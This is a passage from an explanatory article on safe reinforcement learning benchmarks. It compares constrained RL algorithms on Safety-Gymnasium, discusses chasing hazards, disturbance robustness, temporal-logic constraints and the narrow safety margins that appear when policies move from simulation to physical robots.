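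With a target of zero, CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty eliminating violations. Rankings also depended on the robot, so an algorithm that ranks first on one may be a poor choice for another. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall but learned little on the robot arms. Methods with a safety layer, which replaces a proposed action with a nearby one it predicts is safe, did well on the arms but struggled to learn safe behaviour on the Ant.

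Zhao and colleagues also replaced stationary hazards with "ghosts", which follow the same cost rule but move towards the robot. This raised the cost of unconstrained TRPO on every robot they tested and widened the gap between some of the safe algorithms. Safety-Gymnasium also has moving obstacles, but a policy that avoids an obstacle on a regular path could still fail when an obstacle chases the robot.

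Yuan and colleagues' suite tests for a different weakness, which is failure under changed conditions. A researcher can change a robot's mass, add noise to its sensor readings or motor commands, or push it with a simulated gust of wind. Safety-Gymnasium's standard scores come from the same undisturbed simulator in which the agents trained, so they don't show whether an agent would still meet a constraint under such disturbances. However, Yuan and colleagues' tasks are simpler, since a controller balancing a pole on a cart has much less to coordinate than one moving a Humanoid with 17 joints.

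Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that disturbing the sensor readings of only some agents could cause severe safety violations in teams trained to act safely.

Some rules, such as "do not enter the doorway until the other robot has left it", are hard to express as a running total of costs because safety depends on the order of events. *MASA-Safe-RL* (Goodall, Adalat and colleagues, 2025) offers constraints written in temporal logic, a formal language for such rules. A small automaton tracks which relevant events have happened, so the agent does not need to store the whole history. The library also supports limits on the probability of a violation, and tasks in which the agent must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. It is at a very early stage, and its basic algorithms store values in a table, so they would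 need major changes to handle the continuous readings of a Safety-Gymnasium robot.

### From simulation to a physical robot

A policy with a perfect score in simulation may have almost no margin for error on a real machine. The best HalfCheetah policies run close to their speed limit of 3.2096 metres per second, since going slower would lose reward. A policy that holds 3.15 metres per second has a cost of zero. If a physical robot with the same policy ran 2% faster, because of stronger motors or a different floor, its speed would be 3.213 metres per second. It would exceed the limit on every step, and its cost would rise to 1,000.

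A designer could train with a lower limit than the one the policy must meet, or vary the motors and floor during training. Either precaution would probably reduce return in the benchmark, which doesn't reward a policy for keeping a safety margin.

A physical robot using a navigation policy that relies on the default lidar would also need cameras or real lidar to supply the object positions that the default lidar provides in simulation, and those positions would sometimes be wrong.

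Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer well to complex safety-critical uses in the real world, and that the benchmark does not fully include constraints for robots that work alongside people. They describe transferring trained policies to physical robots as a promising direction for future work.
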